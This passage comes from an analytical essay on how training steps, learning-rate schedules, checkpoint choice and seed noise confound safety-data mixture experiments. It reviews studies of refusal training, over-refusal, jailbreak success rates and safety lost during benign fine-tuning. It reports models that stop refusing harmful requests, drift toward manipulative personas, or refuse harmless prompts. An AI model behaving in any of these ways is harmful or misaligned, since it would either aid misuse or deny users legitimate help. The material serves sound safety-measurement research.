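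Warm-up, which is also part of the schedule, had a larger effect. The 3,000-step warm-up took 1.57 billion tokens, which was close to or more than the best training length for the smaller models. These models therefore had to train for longer than they should have to finish the warm-up. In an appendix, Porian and colleagues accept that the original objection could be read as covering warm-up too, though they think it was mainly about decay.

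Hoffmann and colleagues were still right that a mismatched decay raises the loss. Porian and colleagues found that adding a matched cosine decay lowered the loss substantially, and by more at larger budgets. But an error can affect every score without changing which option is best. Porian and colleagues' largest model had 901 million weights, compared with 16 billion in the earlier study, so decay may matter more to the allocation at larger scales. The equal-growth rule has held up well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced errors into the model sizes used to derive it and found that the main results still held when the errors were sizeable.

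In a mixture ablation, the ranking of the arms stays the same if the schedule raises every arm's attack success rate by five points, but it may change if the schedule mostly affects the short arms, as the long warm-up did. The usual fixed-epoch design avoids the 2020 problem in one respect, because every arm finishes its own schedule. The problem returns if researchers compare those arms at the same step to correct for training length.

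### A constant rate with a short final decay

A different schedule removes much of the difficulty. After the warm-up, the learning rate stays at its peak for most of the run and then falls over the last D steps, for example in a straight line:

η(t) = peak × (S − t) / D for the last D steps

In a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, the total number of steps doesn't affect the learning rate until the decay begins. If runs of 100, 200 and 400 steps all had a 10-step warm-up and a 20-step decay, their learning rates would be identical up to step 80. If the decay instead took 20% of each run, it would last 20, 40 and 80 steps, and the finished models would differ in how gradually their learning rates fell.

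The schedule performs about as well as cosine. Hägele and colleagues found that, for a model with 210 million weights, a constant rate with a 20% decay matched a well-tuned cosine schedule at several training lengths. A model with one billion weights averaged 46.20 on standard benchmarks with a linear 20% decay and 46.26 with cosine. In a run of 200,000 steps, even a 5% decay nearly matched cosine. A developer can also use the schedule to test several training lengths from one main run, because only the decay has to be run separately for each length. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this method. Whenever the developers needed a finished model, they copied the current weights and lowered the rate to zero on the copy while the main run continued.

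The best length for the decay is less certain. In *IMU-1* (2026), a 20% decay gave the same training loss as cosine, 3.125, while a 30% decay gave 3.172 and a 10% decay gave 3.234. The 10% result was worse than no decay at all (3.188), which is hard to explain and may be partly noise.

The final learning rate also matters, but the evidence on the best value conflicts. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) compared a linear decay to zero with the common cosine decay to 10% of the peak. A 610-million-weight model had a lower loss after training on 80 tokens per weight with the linear schedule than after training on 200 tokens per weight, two and a half times as many, with the cosine schedule. Yet in the billion-weight experiment by Hägele and colleagues, cosine decay to zero instead of 10% reduced the benchmark average from 46.26 to 45.88. Loss and benchmark scores may be best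 at different final learning rates.

Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints also reduces the noise and takes less compute. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), averaging improved benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points while the learning rate was constant, and the gain shrank once the decay began, as expected if averaging and decay remove the same noise. However, *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) reports that replacing the decay entirely with averaging gave worse results, even after heavy tuning.

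### Data order under a falling learning rate

When the learning rate decays during a run, examples near the end are trained on at a low learning rate. Under linear decay to zero without warm-up, the last quarter of the steps accounts for 6% of the learning rate summed over the run, compared with 2.5% under cosine decay. A developer who saves the best data for the end therefore trains on it when the updates are smallest.

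In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences by training models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens of web text. The text was either shuffled or sorted from lowest to highest quality by an automatic score. The peak learning rate was 0.003, and the standard decay ended at 0.00001.

With a constant learning rate, sorting clearly lowered the loss on high-quality validation text. The researchers then made the decay last for 0%, 6%, 18% or 37% of the run, and separately varied the final learning rate. The longer the decay and the lower its endpoint, the smaller the benefit of sorting, until it became negligible. Average scores on eight benchmarks also depended on the schedule:

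| Schedule | Shuffled | Sorted | Effect of sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 49.13 | 49.73 | +0.60 |
| Constant, then decay | 50.56 | 50.34 | −0.22 |
| Constant, with averaged checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 | +1.01 |

The differences are small, and the two measures don't always agree. Under cosine decay, for example, sorting raised the benchmark average but didn't improve validation loss. Still, a researcher who tested sorting only with a constant rate and a final decay would probably have concluded that it was useless. Luo and colleagues got their best results by lowering the rate only to about a third of its peak and averaging the last checkpoints. *Puro-2B*, the low-budget model mentioned earlier, used a related method that combines sorted data, a constant rate and averaging.

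*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) provides stronger evidence, because its experiments fix the total training and the amount of each kind of data. The main experiments took a 630-million-parameter model already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and trained it on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or about 48% were maths. At each percentage, every arm had the same number of steps and exposures to the data, and only the timing of the maths data varied.

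When the learning rate fell throughout this second phase, introducing the maths early and mixing it with web text gave a lower maths loss than saving it all for the end, but a constant rate reversed this result. The reversal appeared at all three budgets and in a second type of model. In 19 further sets of runs, the best results came from keeping the rate high after introducing the maths data and lowering it only over the last 10% to 40% of the remaining steps.

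Other pretraining results are consistent with this. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the best score came from holding the learning rate constant, then decaying it over the last 10% of training while adding more curated data. Under a cosine schedule, adding that data over the same period slightly lowered the score, perhaps because the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports that when the learning rate falls in sudden steps, the best place for high-quality data can be well before the end of training.

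Most safety mixture ablations avoid this problem by shuffling their data, but order matters when fine-tuning happens in stages. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on a safety task and a capability task in both orders. They gave every task the same number of examples and used 100 steps, a batch size of 16 and a linear decay without warm-up. In all nine pairs, training on the capability task second reduced safety performance more than training on the safety task second reduced capability performance. In one of the largest differences, accuracy on a test of social bias fell from 98% to 55% after training on science questions, while accuracy on the science questions fell by only one point after training on the bias test. The safety tasks measure bias and toxicity, so refusals may behave differently.

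The task that came last had the advantage here, unlike in the results on late data, because each stage had its own schedule. The learning rate went back up at the start of the second stage, so the last task had large updates and no later training to undo them. In a single run with one decay, late examples also have no later training to undo their effect, but their updates are small. Advice to put safety data last could therefore be right for separate stages but wrong for the end of one long run.

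The timing of safety data can also change the number of exposures to it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced safety data, including refusals, after 0%, 20% or 60% of a 600-billion-token run. Starting earlier generally made the models more robust after later fine-tuning on harmless data, although starting at 20% or 60% was best on some tests. An arm that starts at 60% has less of the run left for safety data, so it probably processes less of it than an arm that starts at 0%. All the arms used the same learning-rate schedule, and the best starting point might be different under another schedule.

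### Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss

Keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss can protect against overfitting, but it may reintroduce differences in training length that the design had removed. For example, two arms with the same planned number of steps can have their selected checkpoints at steps 100 and 350. If the schedule decays throughout the run, the earlier checkpoint was also saved before the learning rate had finished decaying.

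This problem is worse when the validation data differ between arms, as in the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, because the mixture then affects checkpoint selection as well as training. In an invented example, a single run produces three checkpoints, and its loss on refusals starts rising early while its loss on harmless answers keeps falling. The last three columns give the average loss on validation sets with different proportions of refusals.

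| Checkpoint | Loss on refusals | Loss on harmless answers | 100% refusals | 50% refusals | 25% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.50 | 1.40 | **0.50** | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| Middle | 0.56 | 1.30 | 0.56 | **0.93** | 1.12 |
| Late | 0.66 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 0.96 | **1.10** |

Each validation set selects a different checkpoint, shown in bold, even though the training was identical. In a real ablation, the arm with the most refusals would get the shortest training, which could change its behaviour. Using one validation set for all the arms would prevent this.

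Run length also affects checkpoint selection. Evaluating every 50 steps gives a 100-step run two checkpoints to choose from and a 400-step run eight. The lowest of eight noisy measurements tends to be lower than the lowest of two, so the longer run has an advantage in validation loss even if its models are no better on average.

Checkpoint selection can also determine the schedule. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained eight configurations at a constant learning rate and found the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss in each. It then decayed the learning rate from that checkpoint for about 20% as long as the constant phase. This is a reasonable way to compare the best loss each configuration can reach, but it can't show how the configurations would perform with equal training, because the starting point and length of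 the decay depend on each one's validation loss.

Safety work has the further problem that a lower loss does not always mean better behaviour, as the eight-epoch runs in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* showed. Similarly, *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) found that models pretrained without any decay performed better after fine-tuning, even though decay usually gives a lower pretraining loss. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss may therefore not have the lowest attack success rate or the least over-refusal.

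## How much steps and learning rates move safety measures when the data stay the same

Training length and learning rate are serious confounds only if they can change safety measures by about as much as the data can. We can test this directly by keeping the data the same, varying the training and comparing how the models behave. Several research groups have done so, but mostly to study how much safety a chat model that already refuses harmful requests loses when it is fine-tuned on ordinary instructions (benign fine-tuning). Only one of the experiments below follows models while they learn to refuse. The models are also small, with about 8 billion weights or fewer in most cases, and several are years old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

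### Learning rate, batch size and "gradient steps"

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 everyday instructions and answers. They sent the model 520 harmful requests and counted a reply as safe if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The attack success rate was 15.96% with standard settings. They then varied the learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation and number of epochs, and the best settings they found lowered the rate to 4.62%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following, rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10, so the safer model had not simply learned less. Because the 4.62% is the best result of a search, it probably slightly overstates the improvement.

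The paper's abstract lists the learning rate, batch size and "gradient steps" as the causes of the improvement. In the experiments, "gradient steps" means gradient accumulation steps, the number of small batches that go into each weight update, and not the number of updates, as the term seems to suggest. More gradient steps therefore mean fewer updates per epoch. For example, with 14,400 examples in small batches of 16, an epoch takes 900 updates without accumulation and 45 with accumulation over 20 batches.

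Kim and colleagues tested gradient accumulation over 1, 5, 10 and 20 batches, and the attack success rate fell as accumulation increased. They think accumulation helps by smoothing the updates, but fewer updates may also simply change the model less. They trained some of these models for more epochs to compensate for slower learning. For the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, they appear to have used 1, 5, 10 and 20 epochs respectively, which would keep the number of updates the same. The attack success rate still fell, so the larger effective batch probably helps by itself.

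The gains were larger for some other models. With tuned settings, the attack success rate fell from 63.46% to 13.27% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 18.27% for a Phi-3 model. The gains were smaller on harder tests such as WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, where the Llama model's rate fell only from 57.50% to 48.85%. Its score on harmless prompts from the same collection also dropped, from 80.48 to 74.76, which may mean that the gentler training preserved some over-refusal along with the safety.

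Changing only the learning rate can have a very large effect on measured safety. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored ordinary training examples by how strongly each pushes a model's weights towards those of an unsafe version. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 of the riskiest Dolly examples for ten epochs with a batch size of 8, which takes 1,250 steps. The attack success rate was 71.27% at a learning rate of 0.00005 and 13.9% at 0.00001.

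In *Benign Samples Matter!*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a different method to pick 100 unusual but harmless Dolly examples and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on them. A judge model scored the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. Harmfulness rose with the learning rate and levelled off above about 0.00005.

A higher learning rate doesn't always make a model less safe, though. In another experiment, Guan and colleagues took a model that had already lost much of its safety in this way and trained it for one epoch on 2,000 clinical questions and answers. Its harmfulness score was 3.39 with a learning rate of 0.000005 in this second stage and 2.78 with a rate of 0.00002. The higher rate presumably erased more of what the model had learned in the first stage.

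Their batch-size results also lack a consistent direction. With 100 selected examples and batch sizes of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40, harmfulness peaked at 10 to 20. Over five epochs, those batch sizes give between 250 updates and about 15, so harmfulness was highest at an intermediate number of updates. But when they mixed selected examples into a set of 2,000 ordinary ones, smaller batches clearly produced more harmful models.

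How far the weights move explains much of the effect of steps and learning rates on safety. Kim and colleagues found that the attack success rate tended to rise with the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights. When they added random noise to the original weights, the model lost its safety while its general ability declined only slowly. A model's weights can therefore move far enough that it stops refusing harmful requests but still scores well on ordinary tasks.

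### More steps of refusal training

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse by repeating the recipe of Bianchi and colleagues with newer base models. They mixed 20,000 Alpaca instructions with 1,000 toxic prompts and safe responses from GPT-4o. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for three epochs, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B for four, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 128. That comes to roughly 490 steps for the smallest model and 660 for the others.

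As training went on, the models refused more toxic prompts, but also more harmless prompts that looked toxic, such as "How to kill a python process". By the end, the two larger models responded safely to over 90% of toxic prompts and the smallest to about three quarters. All three refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

To explain why the two rates rise together, Lu and colleagues use an approximation for how a training step on one prompt, x, changes the reply to another prompt, x′. Leaving out a term that keeps the probabilities adding up to one, it says

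change in log-probability for x′ ≈ η × K(x′, x) × G(x)

Here η is again the learning rate, K measures how similarly the two prompts' outputs respond to changes in the weights, and G measures how far the model's current reply to x is from the target. When K is large, teaching the model to refuse x also teaches it to refuse x′. The estimated similarity between toxic prompts and harmless look-alikes, based on 25 prompts of each kind, was high from the start of training to the end, so each refusal step increased refusals of both.

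In a mixture ablation, more refusal updates could lower an arm's attack success rate and increase its over-refusal, just as a higher proportion of refusals in its data might.

This evidence is limited, however, because the tracking curves for Qwen2.5-1.5B come from mid-run checkpoints rather than finished runs of different lengths. The probability of refusing ordinary prompts reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training, so some of the tendency to refuse may be temporary. Lu and colleagues also didn't vary the learning rate of the refusal training.

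Refusals of toxic prompts and refusals of harmless look-alikes don't have to rise together. The paper's proposed method adds an earlier training stage that separates the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt. With this stage, the same refusal training left Qwen2.5-1.5B answering 83% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a separate over-refusal test, compared with 72% without it. The rate of safe responses to toxic prompts was also higher, at 81% compared with 72%. The amount of over-refusal that a given number of steps causes therefore depends on how well the model could already tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

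### Longer training on ordinary data

Some safety effects appear only after a fair amount of training. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives, meaning rules for calculating the loss or presenting the examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and other chat models on tasks such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using a learning rate of 0.00002, a batch size of 2 and total budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) had similar success rates across the objectives at 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, but clear differences appeared at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens.

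Persona drift took even longer to appear. The researchers measured it by how often a model's answers matched those of a narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic character. It became pronounced only at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, and only under some objectives:

| Objective | How it trains the model | Persona drift at large budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitates target answers | Yes |
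| Direct preference optimization | Compares preferred and rejected answers | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts | Yes |
| Odds ratio preference optimization | Imitates preferred answers and also compares them with rejected ones | No significant drift |
| KL-regularized fine-tuning | Penalizes departures from the original model's predictions | No significant drift |

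A researcher who stopped at 100,000 tokens would probably have concluded that the choice of objective made no difference to persona drift.

The attack results are less consistent than the persona results. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe ordinary supervised fine-tuning as one of the most vulnerable methods. On GSM8K, however, its attack success rate averaged 8.5% across all budgets and attacks, lower than the 10.1% for inoculation prompting and 11.5% for the KL penalty. The ranking therefore depends on the attack and the budget. The larger budgets may also have contained more distinct maths problems. If so, the extra data as well as the extra steps could have caused the drift.

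Tests that vary the number of examples also vary the number of steps, and their results differ on whether safety improves or worsens as both increase. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 to 50,000 Alpaca examples for ten epochs with a batch size of 8, which takes 3,750 to 62,500 steps. They measured safety with a reward model, a separate model that scores replies, and the average score fell from 3.8 to −0.3 as the dataset grew. The number of distinct examples and the number of steps rose by the same factor, so the test can't separate their effects.

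Guan and colleagues found that harmfulness peaked when they trained on the 50 to 100 most unusual Dolly examples, then fell as they added more, even though the runs got longer. They suggest that the added examples were less related to harmfulness. If so, diluting the most unusual examples outweighed the effect of training for longer.

With some data, training length barely affects the attack success rate. Kim and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on samples from Orca, a set of instructions with detailed explanations. The attack success rate was 0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000. At the same number of epochs, the larger sample would have taken more than three times as many steps.

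### Whether more epochs make a model less safe

Varying the number of epochs keeps the examples the same, so it should give a cleaner answer, but the studies disagree about this too. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that the number of epochs had a limited effect on the attack success rate. Kim and colleagues argue that this holds only at high learning rates, where the model loses its safety early and doesn't regain it. Their model's attack success rate stayed high over many epochs at a learning rate of 0.00005, but at 0.00002 it fell from 15.56% to 8.56%, apparently as the number of epochs increased.

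Wang and colleagues found that safety declined over ten epochs in all six combinations of three models and two datasets, at a learning rate of just 0.000005. The decline was often uneven. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights moved quickly in an unsafe direction. The score then fell below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly. An extra thousand steps could therefore have little effect early in a run but a large one later.

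In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models on five datasets for five epochs and sent them 1,840 harmful requests after each epoch. The share of harmful replies generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended close to their original shares. Qwen3-4B, which gave harmful replies to 27% of the requests before fine-tuning, generally became safer. Only Llama-3.2-1B became more harmful on average.

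Safety fell as training continued in one of these last two studies and tended to recover in the other. The conflict is puzzling because both include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on Alpaca, with similar amounts of training. Ten passes over 5,000 examples make 50,000 exposures in one study, and five passes over 12,750 training examples make 63,750 in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues.

Differences in the measures may explain part of the disagreement. An average reward-model score can fall while the share of replies that a classifier labels harmful stays the same, for example if safe replies become less clearly safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used a cleaned version of Alpaca, so the training answers may have differed.

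The learning-rate schedule could also explain the recovery. Both studies tracked checkpoints within a run, so if the learning rate decayed, it was lower in later epochs. Kim and colleagues multiplied the rate by 0.85 at intervals, probably after each epoch, which would leave the tenth epoch at 23% of the initial rate. A recovery in later epochs could therefore come from more passes over the data, smaller updates, or both. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say the cause is still unclear.

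### When a safety judge misreads a broken answer

Longer training can also change a safety measure without changing how dangerous the model is. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the target answer is a single letter for ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and yes or no for BoolQ, the reading comprehension test. After training on these datasets, some models answered the harmful requests in the same style, with a single letter or word that made no sense as a reply.

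The researchers judged harmfulness with Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, which labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. For Qwen3-4B, the version with the highest accuracy on ARC had a harmfulness rate of 48.74%, up from 27.01% before fine-tuning. A reply of "B" to a request for dangerous instructions is useless to an attacker, so much of this apparent loss of safety was a loss of conversational ability. Keyword matching would also count "B" as harmful, because it contains no refusal phrase.

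Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the replies alongside their safety. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model (they used the much older GPT-2), and incoherent text tends to have high perplexity. In their results for Qwen3-4B, harmfulness and perplexity rose together.

The warning applies to mixture ablations because an arm that trains for longer has more chance to overfit to the form of its training answers. If one arm contains many very short answers and also gets more steps, a judge could rate its model as less safe just because the model no longer writes full sentences. This problem affects refusals less, because they are usually coherent sentences that a judge can recognize.

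Even when replies are coherent, the choice of measure can reverse a trend. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca, the share of harmful replies fell between the first and fifth epochs, but the share of requests the model complied with rose overall. The choice of test set can also change the result. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on the SORRY-Bench benchmark but less safe on a set of clearly harmful requests from BeaverTails.

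### How much repeated runs differ

Two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different models, because the seed determines things like the order of the examples and the initial values of any new weights. Sampling can also make the same model give different replies. A difference between two arms has to be clearly larger than this variation to be good evidence of a real effect.

According to Vishnubhotla and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that minor changes to fine-tuning and evaluation, such as a different sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word), substantially changed safety results.

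Guan and colleagues provide some figures for the noise. They ran each of their main experiments three times and reported the mean harmfulness score, from 1 to 5, with its standard deviation:

| Training data for Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.18 ± 0.14 |
| 100 random Dolly examples | 1.21 ± 0.11 |
| All of Dolly, about 14,600 examples | 1.61 ± 0.29 |
| 100 selected Dolly examples | 3.71 ± 0.10 |

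The first row has a standard deviation of 0.14 without any fine-tuning, so some of the variation comes from generating and judging the replies. The effect of selecting the examples is far larger than the noise, but the difference between 100 random examples and the whole dataset is 0.40, which is not much more than the standard deviation for the whole dataset. The standard deviations are rough estimates because they come from three repeats.

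Noise of this kind is unlikely to explain the largest learning-rate effect, from 13.9% to 71.27%. It could explain a gap of two or three percentage points between mixtures, especially when each mixture has only one run.

### Compared with the effect of changing the data

The fairest comparisons come from studies that changed both the training and the data while keeping the model and test the same. In one version of their experiment, Kim and colleagues mixed Bianchi and colleagues' safety data into the fine-tuning set. Wang and colleagues trained on the least risky examples as well as the riskiest. The table shows attack success rates.

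| Study and training set | Starting point | After changing the training | After changing the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Dolly | 15.96% | 4.62% (tuned settings) | 4.81% (added safety data) |
| Kim and colleagues, Alpaca | 18.46% | 8.08% (tuned settings) | 9.81% (added safety data) |
| Wang and colleagues, Dolly | 71.27% | 13.9% (a fifth of the learning rate) | 2.55% (least risky examples) |

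In the first row, tuning the training settings worked as well as adding safety data, since 4.62% and 4.81% differ by only one reply out of 520. However, the tuned model was the best of many, and Kim and colleagues didn't report a similar search over amounts of safety data, so a better mixture might have done more. Replacing Dolly with the same amount of Orca data did more than either, reducing the attack success rate to zero.

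Contrastive data often have a smaller effect. In one arm, Lu and colleagues expanded the refusal mixture with harmless XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones. On the other four over-refusal tests, the share of prompts the models answered usually changed by no more than three percentage points. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on OR-Bench, where the share rose from 34% to 53%. If the researchers added all 250 of XSTest's harmless prompts, the run was only about 1% longer, so extra steps are unlikely to explain that gain. Noise is at least as plausible an explanation for the smaller changes as the new data.

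Most of these results concern safety lost during benign fine-tuning, and their direction doesn't carry over to training meant to teach refusals. In benign fine-tuning, larger or more numerous updates often weaken a chat model's refusals and raise the attack success rate. In refusal training, such updates should lower that rate and increase over-refusal, as they seem to have done in the runs by Lu and colleagues. A safety mixture usually contains both refusals and harmless data. A base model has few existing refusals for the harmless data to erode. In a chat model, the harmless data may erode refusals while the refusal data reinforce them, and we can't predict from the benign fine-tuning results which effect will be stronger.

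Safety measures are probably sensitive to training settings in mixture ablations too, since steps and learning rates affect how far the weights move whatever the data. But the size of the effect in a typical ablation is hard to estimate. The learning rates compared in the table differ by a factor of five, and the test with 3,000 to 50,000 examples multiplied the number of steps by almost 17. Doubling the dataset in a fixed-epoch ablation only doubles the steps and leaves the peak learning rate unchanged, so I expect a smaller effect.

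Attack success and over-refusal may also differ in how much they can still change. If a model already refuses 95% of harmful requests, more training can reduce its attack success rate by at most five points, while its over-refusal can keep rising for much longer. If longer refusal training affects both, as Lu and colleagues' results suggest, differences in run length could distort comparisons of over-refusal more than comparisons of attack success.

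## How published safety papers set training length across mixtures

No published audit seems to cover how safety papers set training length when they compare mixtures, so any field-wide percentage would be a guess. The closest is a short survey of ordinary instruction tuning in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (Moon, Seo and Lim, 2025). It lists ten studies that fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 general instructions, mostly to judge data quality. The studies used 3 to 15 epochs, batch sizes from 8 to 128 and learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005. By the steps formula, the shortest runs took about 24 steps and the longest about 375. Four of the ten entries list no learning-rate schedule.

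Moon and colleagues then tested whether such training choices can change which dataset looks better. They compared two sets of 1,000 examples, the hand-curated LIMA and Alpaca-Longest, which contains the longest entries in Alpaca. They trained Llama-2-7B on each set under 16 combinations of learning rate, schedule, batch size and number of epochs, and GPT-4o judged which model answered better. Alpaca-Longest won under at least five combinations and LIMA under at least two others.

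Both datasets have 1,000 examples, so the two models in each comparison took the same number of steps. Matching the steps isn't enough to show which dataset is better in general, because the result can depend on the settings that both models share. Two safety teams using different settings could each run a careful fixed-step comparison of the same mixtures and reach opposite conclusions.

The best results came from 15 epochs with a batch size of 256, which is about 60 steps. Three epochs, the most common choice in the survey, produced clearly worse models, so many of the surveyed studies may have compared datasets using undertrained models. The two best combinations differed only in their learning-rate schedule and performed almost equally, so the schedule probably mattered less than the amount of training. Under these settings, Alpaca-Longest performed best, as its creators had reported.

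### Four safety papers

Safety papers often give enough detail to work out how much training each arm received. The table below covers four papers from 2024 to 2026 that train models on different safety mixtures. Because the sample is hand-picked, it can show what happens in practice but not how common it is.

The two oldest papers are from 2024. One introduced WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, and added up to 200,000 of its safety examples to 300,000 general instructions. The other, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues), varied the share of safety data in six languages. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) taught refusals to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for the safety examples that best protect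 a model during fine-tuning on another task.

Each row is one comparison, because a paper can match the sizes of its arms in one experiment and not in the next. The step ratio is the number of steps in the largest arm divided by the number in the smallest. Where a paper doesn't give the number of epochs, the ratio is calculated as if every arm had the same number. "Not stated" means the paper's description of its training set-up omits the setting, though the released code might contain it.

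| Comparison | Examples in smallest arm | Examples in largest arm | Training budget | Ratio of steps | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, amount of safety data | 300,000 | 500,000 | 2 epochs | 1.7 | 3% warm-up, decay not stated |
| WildJailbreak, type of safety data | 210,000 | 210,000 | 2 epochs | 1 | 3% warm-up, decay not stated |
| Aakanksha and colleagues, share of safety data | 5,457 | 60,000 | Until convergence | Not stated | 30% warm-up, then constant |
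| Zhang, Loye and colleagues, amount of safety data | 200 | 2,100 | Not stated | About 10 | Not stated |
| Zhang, Loye and colleagues, with and without harmless data | 1,000 | 1,100 | Not stated | 1.1 | Not stated |
| Zhang, Loye and colleagues, filtering | 250 | 250 | Not stated | 1 | Not stated |
| *DataRx*, selection method | Same for every method | Same for every method | 1 epoch | 1 | Not stated |
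| *DataRx*, ratio of task data to safety data | Not stated | Not stated | 1 epoch | Not stated | Not stated |

The descriptions of the four set-ups include no mention of repeat training runs with different random seeds, no rule for choosing a checkpoint, and no comment on differences in steps between arms. The ratio of steps between arms varies from 1 to about 10 even within one paper. Whether a ratio matters also depends on the size of the reported effect, and in several of these comparisons the effect is far too large for the extra steps to explain.

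### Adding safety data to a large base

The WildJailbreak developers say they followed the training recipe in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), which introduced the Tulu 2 models. They kept its two epochs and its learning rate of 0.00002 but cut the batch size from 128 to 32 to save compute. Training on the same data therefore took four times as many steps. They used these settings for every arm, so the change doesn't bias their comparisons.

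Their safety data have four parts: plain harmful requests with refusals, disguised harmful requests with refusals, and harmless requests of both kinds with helpful answers. In the main experiment, they added 50,000 examples from each part to 300,000 general instructions. With all four parts, disguised attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time, and the model refused 1.6% of disguised harmless requests. Without the two harmless parts, it refused 54.4% of those requests. They concluded that the harmless examples prevent over-refusal.

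Leaving out data also shortened the run. If the smaller arms dropped parts of the 200,000 examples, the arm without harmless examples took 25,000 steps and the full arm 31,250. Two other arms help to rule out run length as the explanation for differences in refusal rates. The arm that added only plain harmful requests refused 2.0% of disguised harmless requests, while the arm that added only disguised harmful requests refused 54.8%. Both would have taken about 21,900 steps, so the type of data must be responsible for the gap between them.

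The evidence for the same conclusion is much weaker on XSTest, though. The model without harmless safety examples refused 10.0% of the safe prompts and the full model refused 8.8%, a difference of three prompts out of 250. That difference could easily come from noise or from the extra steps, since each arm had only one run and their training lengths differed by 25%.

The developers also ran a size-matched comparison, in which every arm added 60,000 safety examples to 150,000 general instructions and only the source of the safety examples changed. Each arm therefore took 13,125 steps. When the model was trained on plain requests only, disguised attacks succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the full mixture. When it was trained on disguised requests only, direct harmful requests from the HarmBench test succeeded 15.7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the full mixture. The larger,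 unmatched arms gave nearly the same results, so the conclusion that a model needs both plain and disguised examples doesn't depend on training length.

These experiments also happen to separate training length from safety exposures. The developers added 20,000 and 40,000 safety examples both to the full set of general instructions and to half of it. The runs on the full set were nearly twice as long, but each processed the same number of safety examples:

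| Safety examples | General examples | Steps | Safety share of examples | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 150,000 | 10,625 | 11.8% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 20,000 | 300,000 | 20,000 | 6.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 40,000 | 150,000 | 11,875 | 21.1% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 40,000 | 300,000 | 21,250 | 11.8% | 3.5% | 3.2% |

Without any of these safety examples, more than 70% of the disguised attacks succeeded. Doubling the general data made almost no difference by comparison, even though it nearly doubled the training steps and almost halved the share of safety data. We would expect this if the number of times the model saw safety examples mattered most. Longer training and dilution could also have cancelled each other out, and four single runs can't exclude that. But the results nearly match at both sizes, which makes a coincidence less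 likely.

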